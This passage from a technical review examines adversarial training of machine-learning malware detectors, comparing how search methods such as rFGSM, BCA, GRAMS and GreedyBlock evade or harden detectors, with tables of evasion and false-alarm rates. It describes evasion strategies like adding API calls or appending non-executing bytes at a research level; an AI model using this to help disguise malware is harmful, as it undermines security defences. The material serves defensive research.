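One likely reason is that the searches add very different numbers of API calls. dFGSM can add thousands at once, while the search of Grosse and colleagues adds one per step, so at most 50. Training on dFGSM examples may help a detector recognise malware with a huge number of extra calls but leave blind spots close to the original file. BCA also adds one call per step, and it evaded the dFGSM detector 27.4% of the time, compared with 7.3% for BGA, which can add many per step. The detector trained with the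 search of Grosse and colleagues had the opposite weakness. BCA evaded it with 14.1% of the malware, hardly more than the 14.0% it missed when no calls were added, but dFGSM and rFGSM each succeeded with 69.3%. Counting the calls that each search added would be necessary to confirm this explanation.

rFGSM's random rounding can produce versions with few or many additions, which may explain why its detector did best. The four SLEIPNIR searches evaded it only 5.9% to 7.0% of the time. The search of Grosse and colleagues reached 35.0%, or about 1,330 files. The detector had already missed about 217 of the 3,800 files unaltered. If those still passed, the alterations hid about 31% of the malware that it had originally caught.

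An attacker could also try all five searches on each file and keep any version that evades detection. The evasion rates for the individual searches imply that this would work against the rFGSM detector between 35.0% and 37.8% of the time, again assuming that the detector still misses the malware it missed before modification.

The Grosse method's different behaviour must come from how the searches move through S(x), or from the ability of some searches to continue where others stall. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute it to the method's objective, which is to raise the detector's benign output instead of the loss, but with two labels both objectives point the search in the same direction.

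### The cost in false alarms

The rFGSM detector was 91.3% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 91.9% for the ordinary one, a difference small enough that it could be chance in a test of 7,600 files. But its false positive rate was 11.8% rather than 8.2%, so it flagged about 137 more of the 3,800 benign files. Its false negative rate was lower, at 5.7% rather than 8.1%. Because half the test files were malware, these two differences mostly cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

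The rFGSM detector's extra detections and extra false alarms would not cancel out where malware is rare. If a scanner checked 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, the ordinary detector would catch about 92 of the malicious files and flag 812 benign ones, while the rFGSM detector would catch about 94 and flag 1,168. Only about one alarm in 13 would then be genuine, compared with one in ten for the ordinary detector. Either rate would make a scanner hard to use on its own, so the experiment is more informative about training methods than about finished products. No scanner on VirusTotal had flagged the benign test files, but comparing the networks with those scanners is unfair to the networks because the researchers had chosen the files for that reason.

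Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that false positives rise because adding API calls can make malware resemble benign programs. A detector that learns to flag the altered malware will also flag some benign programs that resemble it. This is the conflict described earlier between S(x) and ordinary benign programs.

The other methods shifted the errors differently:

| Training method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
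|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| dFGSM | 92.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| rFGSM | 91.3% | 11.8% | 5.7% |
| BGA | 92.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| BCA | 91.6% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Grosse | 90.8% | 4.3% | 14.0% |

Training with BGA did not measurably worsen performance on unaltered files, and it reduced the highest evasion rate from 99.7% to 68.4%. Training with rFGSM reduced that rate much further, but the resulting detector flagged more benign files. Some of its advantage could therefore come from labelling more files malicious. The comparison would be fairer if the attacks were repeated after adjusting each detector's probability threshold so that all six had the same false positive rate.

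The experiment also used only one trained network for each method. With 3,800 malicious test files, the choice of files makes the 35.0% figure uncertain by only about 1.5 percentage points. Retraining from different random starting parameters could change the figure by more, and the published results don't measure that variation.

### Counting the versions seen in training

Running every attack on every detector takes time, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues wanted a measure that would indicate robustness during training. They proposed the blind-spot covering number, the average share of each malicious file's permitted versions that a search produces in training:

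N(A) = E[ y·|S_A(x)| / 2ᵏ ]

S_A(x) is the set of versions of x that search A has produced, and k is the number of API calls absent from x. The label y is 1 for malware and 0 for benign files, so only malware counts. The idea is that training on more adversarial examples approximates the inner maximum more fully, which should make the network more robust.

For real files, this ratio is practically zero. As calculated earlier, a program with 100 API calls has 2²²⁶⁶¹ permitted versions, and 150 epochs can supply at most 150 of them. Its ratio therefore starts with more than 6,800 zeros after the decimal point.

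The average also gives far more weight to programs with many API calls. Each extra call in the original file halves the number of permitted versions, so one version of a program with 120 calls counts about a million times as much as one version of a program with 100. Producing 150 versions of the smaller program would barely change the total.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues considered that computing the exact covering number would take too much computation, so they counted the distinct malware vectors, original or altered, that the network saw over all epochs and divided by the number of original malware files. They called this ratio a probabilistic approximation of the covering number, but unlike the exact number, it does not involve the size of S(x).

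They counted the vectors with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items have already appeared. It converts each vector into a few positions in a long row of zeros and sets those positions to 1. If all of a vector's positions are already 1, the filter counts it as a repeat. This can be wrong when other vectors have set those positions, but the filter never counts a repeat as new. The true counts may therefore be higher than the reported ones.

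The table compares the counts with each detector's evasion rate averaged over the five attacks:

| Training method | Distinct vectors per original | Average evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 12.1% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 28.9% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 32.3% |
| Grosse | 1.6 | 41.2% |
| BCA | 1.0 | 79.5% |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 88.1% |

Al-Dujaili and colleagues report that the number of distinct vectors a detector saw correlates with its robustness. The average evasion rates support this, with a correlation coefficient of −0.91. But an attacker would use the most successful search, and the correlation with the highest evasion rate is only −0.76. With six detectors, that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a coefficient stronger than about −0.81. The main exception is the dFGSM detector. It saw more distinct vectors than the detector trained with the search of Grosse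 and colleagues, yet its highest evasion rate was 99.2%, compared with 69.3% for the other detector.

Even a strong correlation among these six would not make the count a reliable guide. A designer could add one random API call to each malicious file in every epoch. Almost every resulting version would be new, so the count would approach 150, far above rFGSM's 4.0. Such training would probably achieve little, since Podschwadt and Takabi found that random additions rarely fool a detector, and Goodfellow and colleagues gained almost nothing from training on random noise. The count includes versions that the detector classifies correctly, so it does not really measure blind spots.

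The average of 4.0 distinct vectors per malicious file is also surprisingly low, since training presented each file or one of its versions 150 times. The 11,400 malicious files in the training set produced about 46,000 distinct vectors in 1.7 million presentations. If many features stop at fractional values, random rounding should easily produce a new version each time.

A likely explanation is that the network soon learned to withstand rFGSM, so the search found no altered version that was harder to detect than the original and kept returning the original, as it did for the file that Huang and colleagues tracked. If this was common, much of the later training used unaltered malware and differed little from ordinary training. An overfull Bloom filter could also have lowered the count.

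BCA's count of 1.0 means that 150 epochs of searching gave the network about as many different malware vectors as ordinary training did. This fits BCA's tendency to stall, but training with it still lowered the evasion rate of BCA attacks from 41.7% to 7.9%.

The count covers all 150 epochs, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which may have come from a much earlier epoch. When ALFA-group adapted the code for the 2019 competition, it told participants in the instructions that they could ignore the module that computes the measure.

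### Looking at the detectors' decisions

Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledged that the count does not show where the altered files lie relative to benign files or to the decision boundary. Huang and colleagues, an overlapping team, tried to visualize this for the ordinary detector and the four SLEIPNIR detectors, but left out the detector trained with the search of Grosse and colleagues.

The experiment first ran all four SLEIPNIR searches from one malicious file and from 200 random members of its S(x). On the detectors trained with dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA, the final losses were close to zero from every starting point. The detector trained with BCA resisted only the BCA search.

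Huang and colleagues next examined how the average loss changes when the network's parameters change. Earlier research on ordinary training had linked a flat loss around the final parameters to good performance on new data. They drew two random directions, scaled them to the size of the network's weights, and computed the loss on a grid of points around the trained parameters. The loss, which included altered files from all four searches, was smooth around the three more robust detectors and irregular around the BCA and ordinary ones.

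This test is less useful without examples from other searches. With only its own training examples, the BCA detector showed a small bump according to the text, while a figure caption describes it as flat but not robust. The plots also could not be used to rank the other three detectors.

Huang and colleagues then used self-organising maps to visualise the detectors' decisions. Each map is a 50-by-50 grid of cells holding feature vectors, which are trained so that neighbouring cells hold similar ones. The researchers coloured each cell by the probability of "benign" that the detector assigned to its vector, then placed each real or altered file on the cell with the closest vector.

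On maps built from each detector's own training examples, one altered file lay close to the boundary for rFGSM, about three for BGA, and about seven for dFGSM. For BCA, some altered files lay inside benign regions. rFGSM, BGA, and dFGSM, the three best detectors by average evasion rate, rank in the same order on that measure. Huang and colleagues concluded that robustness is more closely linked to where altered files lie relative to the boundary than to flatness.

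The evidence for this is weak because it rests on counting points by eye in five pictures whose ranking the researchers already knew. Placing vectors with 22,761 entries on a grid also distorts the distances between them. More seriously, neither the maps nor the loss plots included the search of Grosse and colleagues, which evaded the dFGSM detector 99.2% of the time. The pictures can therefore make that detector look far safer than the evasion table does.

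### Retests with stronger searches

Verwer and colleagues retrained detectors with rFGSM and BGA on the competition data. They trained for 50 epochs instead of 150 and attacked the results with rFGSM and the three versions of GRAMS. They also trained detectors with GRAMS itself. The evasion rates for three of their detectors were:

| Attack | rFGSM training | BGA training | GRAMS training with random jumps |
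|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| rFGSM | 8.0% | 19.9% | 8.5% |
| GRAMS, plain | 42.4% | 53.8% | 9.2% |
| GRAMS, random jumps | 63.6% | 62.9% | 9.8% |
| GRAMS, ten restarts | 61.7% | 90.8% | 16.0% |

The results for the older search are fairly close to those from 2018, when rFGSM evaded the rFGSM detector 5.9% of the time and the BGA detector 17.8% of the time. This similarity, despite the shorter training, gives some reassurance about relying on single training runs.

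GRAMS also only adds API calls, so the much higher rates reflect failures within the same S(x) that SLEIPNIR trained on. They suggest that the 35.0% for the 2018 rFGSM detector was well below its true worst case. But Verwer and colleagues did not run GRAMS on the original network, and the shorter training may explain part of the difference.

Training with a better search made the detector much harder to evade. The highest evasion rate was 16.0% against the detector trained with GRAMS and random jumps, compared with 63.6% against the rFGSM detector. On unaltered files, the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell only slightly, from 0.922 to 0.907. Verwer and colleagues submitted a version with more training to the competition, where the search of Grosse and colleagues evaded it only 9.7% of the time.

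Training with the strongest search, which used ten restarts, did not produce the best detector. No attack evaded that detector more than 18.2% of the time, but it missed 16.3% of malware even without any alterations. It had completed only 30 epochs, so longer training might have helped. The strongest attacks in this comparison were all versions of GRAMS, so a different search could find more failures in the GRAMS-trained detectors.

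Tests on Android apps give a less favourable picture of rFGSM training. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, trained detectors on MalScan, a collection of 23,196 apps, using 10,000 binary features. They developed a search that looks for the smallest number of feature changes that will evade a detector. The evasion rates depended heavily on how many changes they allowed:

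| Limit on changed features | Ordinary training | rFGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.75% | 51.35% |
| 50 | 100.00% | 92.01% |
| None | 100.00% | 99.45% |

rFGSM training therefore made evasion harder without preventing it. The median successful attack changed ten features instead of four. The false positive rate roughly doubled, from 3.13% to 6.45%, while the false negative rate fell from 2.13% to 1.13%, much the same trade as in 2018.

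The algorithm as printed can both add and remove features, but SLEIPNIR's S(x) forbids removal. The 99.45% figure is therefore more relevant to an attacker who can replace or remove parts of a program, and it does not measure how often the detector fails within S(x).

*MalPurifier* (2023) reports an even worse result on DREBIN, the Android collection that Grosse and colleagues used. An rFGSM-trained detector was 14.94% accurate against rFGSM itself and 6.12% accurate against the attack Grosse and colleagues used, although it was 97.96% accurate against random noise that switches features on and off. In the 2018 experiment, rFGSM training had stopped almost all rFGSM attacks, so even protection against the attack used in training does not carry over reliably to other data and training set-ups.

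Al-Dujaili and colleagues did not build or run any altered program, so the 2018 evasion rates describe feature vectors only.

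## Must the worst cases used in training be working programs?

In the 2018 experiment, the altered files were only feature vectors. A real attacker needs a working program that still does harm, and many of the vectors an inner search visits may not match any such program. Training on those vectors could waste effort on attacks nobody can carry out, or make the detector worse on ordinary files. Building a working program for every training example avoids this risk but can take more than a thousand times as long.

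The evidence so far suggests that the worst-case examples used in training need not be working programs. It matters more whether they change the features that a real attack would change. Unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate do this for some detectors but not for others.

### From a feature vector back to a program

A procedure ψ converts a program z into its feature vector x = ψ(z). The inner maximisation starts from x and returns an altered vector x′. To use x′, an attacker needs a program z′ that behaves like z and satisfies ψ(z′) = x′. Finding z′ is called the inverse mapping problem. ψ generally has no inverse, since some vectors match no program and others match only programs that behave differently from z. ψ is also not differentiable, so an attacker cannot propagate the loss gradient back to the program.

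Changes to a real program also have side effects. Code that adds one API call may bring in several others, so an attacker cannot always change one feature without changing others.

For detectors that read raw bytes, every vector is a file, but hardly any of these files run. MalConv, a widely studied network of this type, reads up to about two million bytes. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, point out that changing a single byte without accounting for the others would probably make the program useless.

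Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions that a realisable change has to meet:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker can actually make this kind of change to a program.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered program still does what the original did.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change survives any cleaning of the file before classification.
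- **Plausibility:** the result still looks like a legitimate program on inspection.

SLEIPNIR's add-only rule is mainly a rough way of meeting the second condition. The third is easy to overlook. Grosse and colleagues added entries to Android app manifests, but Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* that preprocessing could remove such entries before the detector reads the app. Some attacks on Windows programs change only bytes that never run. Blanking those bytes before classification stops most of these attacks, although Lucas and colleagues warn that an attacker could disguise which bytes run.

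### How an impossible example can help or harm

The realisable members of the perturbation set S(x) form a subset, R(x), so the highest loss over S(x) is at least as high as the highest loss over R(x). A detector that is right on all of S(x) is also right on every realisable version. If training could produce such a detector, unrealistic examples would not harm robustness.

In practice, a search returns one member of S(x), and training lowers the loss on that member but not necessarily on the others. The impossible members of S(x) may resemble benign files, so learning to flag them causes false alarms. S(x) may also leave out alterations that an attacker could make. If the designer allows 50 changed features and a real alteration changes 80, training never covers it.

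The four-feature detector from the discussion of binary searches shows both a benefit and a drawback. Its score is s = 0.8 + 1.2x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.4x₃ − 0.9x₄, and it labels a file malicious when s is positive. Suppose no working version of the malware at (1,0,0,0) can have the fourth feature. The worst working version is then (1,1,1,0), which scores 0.1 and which the detector still labels malicious. The search ignores this restriction and returns (1,1,1,1), which scores −0.8.

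A training step on (1,1,1,1) raises the constant and all four weights by the same amount, say 0.08. This raises the score of (1,1,1,0) from 0.1 to 0.42. A step of the same size on (1,1,1,0) would have raised its score by just as much, so training on the impossible example improves robustness equally well here.

But a benign file that has only the fourth feature starts with a score of −0.1. The step on the impossible example raises that score to 0.06, so the detector now flags the file. The step on the realisable example raises it only to −0.02, and the file still passes. Training on the impossible example weakened evidence that a file is benign, even though no attacker could have exploited that evidence. Benign files in the same batch would oppose this change, and a neural network has more freedom than a linear detector to treat the two files differently.

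### The dispute over cheap examples

In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealisable examples, which are easier to generate, is good enough. According to Bostani and colleagues' summary of the malware results, detectors trained on unrealisable examples were less robust against realistic attacks than those trained on realisable ones. Adversarial training had only a slight effect on performance on unaltered files.

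Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in the extended journal version of the 2020 work on realisability. According to Bostani and colleagues, that paper reports that realisable examples give better robustness and that unrealistic ones reduce accuracy on ordinary files. Their own study, which shares four researchers with the paper, qualifies both claims.

That study introduces Rubik, a framework for varying one part of adversarial training while holding the others fixed. Bostani and colleagues applied it to two collections of Android apps, with about 150,000 and 323,000 apps, of which roughly a tenth were malware. They used two sets of binary features. They cut the larger set, DREBIN, to its 10,000 most distinctive features, and any one app has very few of these. The smaller set, RAMDA, has 379 features and is much denser. They trained a linear support vector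 machine (SVM), a decision tree and a neural network modelled on the one Grosse and colleagues used.

Four attacks supplied the training examples. PGD and JSMA (the search that Grosse and colleagues had adapted) are unrealistic because they change features without checking that an app could have the resulting combination. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid are realistic. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid uses only the detector's decisions. The researchers also varied how many features an attack could change, from 5 to 100, and the share of malware they altered in training, from 10% to 100%. They spent over six months training more than 1,000 detectors, and tested robustness only with the two realistic attacks.

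The realistic examples in this training were not working apps either. Altering a real app takes more than 200 seconds, while PGD or JSMA takes less than a tenth of a second. Bostani and colleagues therefore worked out in advance how each permitted change to an app would alter its feature vector, then made the resulting changes directly to the vectors. This took about one second per example, but training a neural network with PK-Greedy still took around 15 hours per pass through the data.

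The table gives the results for neural networks on the smaller collection. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in the detection rate for altered malware, compared with a network trained only on ordinary files. The limit on changed features was the same in training and testing.

| Features | Limit | Tested with | PGD training | JSMA training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
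| 10,000 | 50 | PK-Greedy | 32.6 | 59.3 | 63.6 (PK-Greedy) |
| 10,000 | 50 | EvadeDroid | 27.6 | 48.4 | 0.3 (PK-Greedy) |
| 10,000 | 80 | PK-Greedy | 26.4 | 36.3 | 0.0 (EvadeDroid) |
| 10,000 | 80 | EvadeDroid | 29.6 | 50.9 | 17.7 (EvadeDroid) |
| 379 | 90 | PK-Greedy | 45.7 | 47.8 | 63.2 (PK-Greedy) |
| 379 | 90 | EvadeDroid | 57.6 | 61.0 | 31.0 (PK-Greedy) |
| 379 | 50 | PK-Greedy | 47.4 | 51.2 | 86.0 (EvadeDroid) |
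| 379 | 50 | EvadeDroid | 59.4 | 65.4 | 84.8 (EvadeDroid) |

With 379 features, training on EvadeDroid examples clearly worked best, which agrees with the findings of Dyrmishi and colleagues. With 10,000 features, EvadeDroid examples did not give the best protection even against EvadeDroid. Training on one realistic attack gave almost no protection against the other, while the unrealistic JSMA examples helped against both.

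A likely reason is that each realistic attack can make only certain changes. Two attacks may change few of the same features when there are 10,000 to choose from, but they are more likely to overlap when there are only 379. Bostani and colleagues plotted how often training and attack changed each feature, and found that EvadeDroid training on the smaller set altered many features that both realistic attacks rely on. They published these plots only for the smaller set, so the explanation for the larger one is a guess.

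The two studies agree more closely on ordinary accuracy. Realistic training did little harm to it in any of the detectors. Unrealistic training also did little harm in neural networks, whose F1 scores on the larger feature set were between 88.8% and 89.7%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. But it made the linear SVM much less accurate, as the four-feature example would suggest. PGD training lowered the SVM's F1 score from 86.1% to 72.6% on the larger set and from 71.3% to 51.8% on the smaller one.

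On the smaller set, that SVM had also gained 74.9 points of robustness against PK-Greedy, more than twice as much as with realistic training. Some of this gain may come from flagging more apps of every kind, but how much is unknown because the evaluation does not hold the false positive rate fixed.

Bostani and colleagues also dispute the idea that training needs the examples with the highest loss. PGD found higher losses than JSMA, yet JSMA training made the neural networks in the table more robust in every comparison. Across all three types of detector, however, JSMA did better than PGD in only 120 of 240 cases, so the result does not favour weaker searches in general. It is also compatible with the min-max argument, because a high loss at an impossible vector is weak evidence about the highest loss in R(x).

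Small differences in these results, such as a gap of five points, may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.3 and 48.4 points in the table is too large to explain that way. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seeds instead of repeating each experiment, and acknowledge that the same detector's F1 score can vary between runs. One decision tree detected 58.1% of altered malware when trained with a limit of 50 features, 18.8% with a limit of 55 and 49.2% with a limit of 60. Nothing about the attack explains this drop and recovery.

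They also criticize Dyrmishi and colleagues for not testing against some attacks with full knowledge of the detector, which may have made the reported robustness too high. But an attack with full knowledge isn't always the worst case. EvadeDroid uses far less information about the detector than PK-Greedy does, yet most of the PGD-trained networks with the larger feature set were less robust to it, because the two attacks have different transformations available.

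### Training on real executables

Detectors that read raw bytes take the program itself as input, so they can't be trained on altered lists of features instead. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues trained such detectors on altered Windows programs that were meant to keep working. They mainly used MalConv and repeated the experiments with a second network, AvastNet.

Training and testing used three types of attack. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones. The second, displacement, moves code within the program and adds instructions that have no effect. The third appends bytes that never run. All three use the detector's gradients to choose among possible changes. The displacement and appending attacks could enlarge a file by at most 1%, 3% or 5%.

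The replacement attack originally took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data needed 220,000 altered programs, or about 31 years of computation. Lucas and colleagues stopped each attack after at most ten rounds of changes instead of 200, removed inefficiencies from the code, and ran attacks in parallel on more than 140 workers across 13 servers. These changes shortened a pass to between one and ten days.

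To test the detectors, they attacked 100 malicious programs, allowing up to 200 rounds. An attack succeeded if it brought a program's malicious score below the threshold at which the detector flags 0.1% of benign files. Setting the threshold separately for each detector makes the comparison fairer than in the 2018 experiment, where the false positive rates differed.

Training on random changes of the same types, known as data augmentation, protected the detector much less than training on attacks, even though the randomly changed programs still worked. Data augmentation often helps image classifiers cope with ordinary variations such as cropping. Here, training on random displacements lowered the displacement attack's evasion rate from 90% to 78%, while training on displacements chosen to mislead the detector lowered it to 13%. Random appended bytes lowered the appending attack's rate from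 84% to 79%, while chosen bytes lowered it to 30%. Random replacements had no effect.

The training attacks also did not have to be as thorough as the test attacks. After training with one round of displacement per program, an attack of 200 rounds succeeded 30% of the time. The success rate fell to 16% with three rounds in training, 13% with five and 9% with ten. This is more encouraging than the retests of rFGSM training, where stronger searches found many failures that the training search had missed. But the test used the same type of attack as the training, just with more rounds.

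In the best case that Lucas and colleagues report, the displacement attack's evasion rate fell from 90% to 5%. These two numbers do not seem to be directly comparable. Figures in the team's follow-up study suggest that 90% is the average over the three limits on file growth, while 5% is the rate at the 1% limit, where the original rate was 78%. The average over the three limits fell to 8% or 9%, so the improvement is large either way.

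Results for the other attacks were weaker. The replacement attack's success rate fell from 26% to 6%, but it had never been very successful. The appending attack still succeeded 30% of the time after training against it. Training on stronger appending examples, with files enlarged by up to 5%, made evasion easier and cut the share of ordinary malware caught at a 0.1% false positive rate from 96% to 17%. A detector that confuses benign and malicious files needs a much higher threshold to avoid false alarms, so an attacker can get below it more easily.

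Training on all three attacks together gave average evasion rates of 14% for displacement, 13% for replacement and 21% for appending. The resulting detector caught 91% of unaltered malware at the same false positive rate, five percentage points less than the original detector.

### Files that could never run

Lucas and colleagues also tried training on broken files. Their Greedy method estimates which bytes most influence the detector, wherever they are in the file, and changes up to 1% of them to raise the loss. The altered file is usually no longer a valid program. Training on these files still reduced the success of displacement attacks by 26%, replacement attacks by 16% and appending attacks by 36%. But it lowered the share of unaltered malware caught from 96% to 86%, a larger drop than training on any of the real attacks caused at moderate settings.

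A year later, much the same team improved the method in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The new version, GreedyBlock, groups the changed bytes into one to five continuous blocks, because displacement and appending attacks also leave continuous runs of misleading bytes. It alters only one file in each batch instead of half, which reduces the damage to ordinary accuracy. The method also uses dropout, which randomly sets some inputs and internal values to zero during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on a few bytes.

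The table compares the most robust detector from each type of training. Where an attack has three limits on file growth, the table gives the lowest and highest evasion rates. The last column shows total computing time, converted from seconds.

| Training | Replacement | Displacement | Appending | Unaltered malware caught | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 78–99% | 65–95% | 96% | – |
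| Replacement | 7% | 57–88% | 70–94% | 96% | 341 |
| Displacement | 13% | 5–11% | 36–71% | 93% | 117 |
| Appending | 19% | 50–80% | 19–50% | 87% | 6 |
| All three | 13% | 10–21% | 9–33% | 91% | 173 |
| Greedy | 30% | 55–79% | 49–70% | 76% | 2 |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 5–16% | 8–17% | 96% | 11 |

The GreedyBlock detector's highest evasion rate was 17%, about half the 33% for the best detector trained on working programs. It also caught as much unaltered malware as the original detector did. If these results hold up, realistic examples are unnecessary for training detectors of this kind.

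Training with GreedyBlock saves time, but less than the title suggests. The 173 days for training on all three attacks is the total across many machines running at once, so the actual wait was much shorter. GreedyBlock took eleven days as a single process, which makes it far easier for a team without 13 servers to use.

The comparison also favours GreedyBlock in one respect, because Lucas and colleagues trained 375 versions with different settings and reported the one that did best on the same 100 malicious programs used to measure the evasion rates. The best of 375 will usually look somewhat better on those programs than on new ones. With 100 programs, a rate of 17% is also uncertain by about seven percentage points.

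It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the altered files, because the move to blocks coincided with dropout, smaller changes, longer training and fewer altered files per batch. Dropout could also have improved the detectors trained on real attacks. The experiment shows that broken files can be part of a very effective training method, but it does not measure how much robustness they add compared with working programs when all else is equal.

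Testing the detectors still required working programs, and attacking all 375 detectors took several months. To save time, Lucas and colleagues looked for quick measurements that would predict robustness, such as the size of a detector's gradients and its resistance to the fast appending attack. The predictions had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the measured results, and they allowed the team to find the most robust detector with 20% to 50% of the computation. A designer can use the predictions to choose which detectors to attack, but replacing the attacks with them would be risky, since a new training method might change the gradients without making the detector robust.

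### Editing behaviour reports

Some antivirus products run a suspicious program in an isolated environment (a sandbox) and classify a written report of what it does. In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues studied a neural network that detects malware from such reports and is one component of a well-known commercial antivirus. The reports contain about 1,000 entries on average, which include the files, registry keys, commands and API calls that a program used.

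To train this detector on working programs, the designer would have to run each program again after every change, collect the new report and classify it. Each run lasted 150 seconds. Full training had 15 iterations of 50,000 to 200,000 changes each, so the runs alone would have taken between 31,250 and 125,000 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues put the average at seven years on their equipment.

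That estimate assumes that programs run one after another. If the task divided perfectly among 140 machines, the number used in the work on raw executables, seven years would become about 18 days. The method is therefore very expensive for a research group, but it might be possible for a large company.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues instead edited the reports directly, which took an average of 45 hours. They first listed which edits correspond to something an attacker could make a program do. Their list allows additions in every category and replacements in every category except API calls, where a replacement might break the program. It excludes removals, because they would usually require the source code. Allowing replacements makes these rules somewhat more permissive than SLEIPNIR's add-only rule, since an attacker can often rename a file without affecting what the program does.

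An edit also has to be consistent. If a program writes a file and later runs it, a new name for that file must appear in both places. The researchers checked by hand, on a few programs, that such changes were possible without breaking the malware. They did not build altered programs for training or the main tests.

The inner search, part of a method called AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. At each step it chooses a type of edit, a section of the report and a way to fill in the new entry, and it receives a reward if the detector labels the report benign. The detector then trains on the original reports and the edited ones, including those that failed to fool it, and the search starts again against the retrained detector. Every edit comes from the permitted list, so if that list is correct, the search produces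 only reports that a working program could generate.

After training, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch against the final detector and tested it on malware held back from training. This is a stricter test than reusing the old attacker, whose tricks the detector has already seen. The evasion rates depended on how many entries the attacker could change:

| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
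|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Both limits allow many changes for a report of about 1,000 entries, and the ordinary detector often failed after as few as ten. The evasion rate for a second detector, which also identified the malware family, fell from nearly 100% to at most 0.5%. The paper's text describes the final rate as always zero, which the 1.6% contradicts, though the difference has little practical importance.

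Unrealistic examples were almost useless here, probably because gradient-based changes to a report often produce text that no program would generate, and so miss the weaknesses that a real attacker uses. GreedyBlock's broken files avoid this problem because they contain the same kind of misleading byte sequences as real attacks. Training on an impossible input helps only if it changes the same weights that a realisable input would.

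AutoRobust training also changed what the detector relied on. An explanation tool, which finds a small part of the report that is enough to produce the same label, pointed mostly to files before this training. Afterward, it pointed less to files and more to registry keys, API calls and commands. In the detector that identified malware families, API calls, the only entries the attacker could not replace, became the most important category. This fits the account of fragile features by Ilyas and colleagues, with file names as the fragile feature.

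Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also claim a theoretical guarantee. They prove that a detector withstands a share p of attacks exactly when the best possible attacker's expected reward is 1 − p. This follows almost directly from giving the attacker a reward of 1 for evasion and 0 otherwise. Applying the result requires the best attacker, and there is no proof that reinforcement learning has found it. The measured rates of 0.0% and 1.6% are therefore lower bounds on the true evasion rate, like those from PGD.

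The data may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. The 17,600 malicious programs came from only three families, which the researchers chose because they show their harmful behaviour without an internet connection. The benign programs came from a public software repository. Even the ordinary detector was 99.0% accurate, so the two classes must be easy to tell apart. A detector can more easily do without fragile clues when many others are available.

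Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that designers have an advantage over attackers, because an attacker has to build a working program while the designer needs only the report that such a program would produce. But the designer's list of permitted edits has to be complete, because an attacker needs only one type of change that is missing from it. For example, someone with the malware's source code could remove entries from its report, and AutoRobust's training and tests did not include removals.

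## Does the protection extend to attacks and malware that training never saw?

An attacker can surprise a hardened detector by searching the permitted changes more cleverly, by making a change that the designer did not permit, or by writing new malware. Each kind of surprise concerns a different part of the min-max formula:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem guarantees protection only against new search methods, and only for files whose maximum loss over S(x) is below 0.69. A better search can get closer to that maximum but cannot exceed it. A new kind of change produces versions outside S(x), which the formula does not cover, and new malware changes the distribution behind the expectation E.

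### Training against several searches at once

SLEIPNIR's detectors withstood the search used in their training but often failed against other searches of the same S(x). One remedy is to run several searches on every file and train on the version with the highest loss. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) adapted this idea from image research and called it a mixture of attacks.

Two earlier examples show why a mixture of searches could help. On the four-feature detector, BCA stalls at a loss of 0.47, while dFGSM with a threshold of 0.5 reaches the true maximum of 1.17. On the detector with two interacting features, dFGSM returns the original file with a loss of 0.13, while BCA adds one feature and reaches 0.97. A mixture of the two finds the maximum on both detectors. In general, a mixture finds a loss at least as high as any of its members. The result is still a lower bound on the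 true maximum, and running four searches takes about four times the computation of running one.

Attackers can use mixtures too. Li and Li also tested an iterated version that restarts all the searches from the best point found so far, so one search can continue where another has stalled.

One study compared six Android detectors under 26 attacks. One detector was an ordinary network. Three were single networks, each trained against a different attack: rFGSM, one version of PGD, or a mixture of four versions of PGD. The other two were ensembles of networks trained against that mixture. The mixture-trained detectors withstood attacks significantly better than the other networks, but they flagged more benign apps. None of the six withstood the iterated mixtures of attacks or the attacks that make malware resemble benign apps.

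These two failures probably have different causes. An iterated mixture searches the permitted changes more thoroughly, so its success shows that training left some versions of the malware with a high loss. Attacks that imitate benign apps may succeed because some permitted versions of malware have nearly the same features as real benign apps. A better search during training cannot remove that overlap.

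### Averaging several networks

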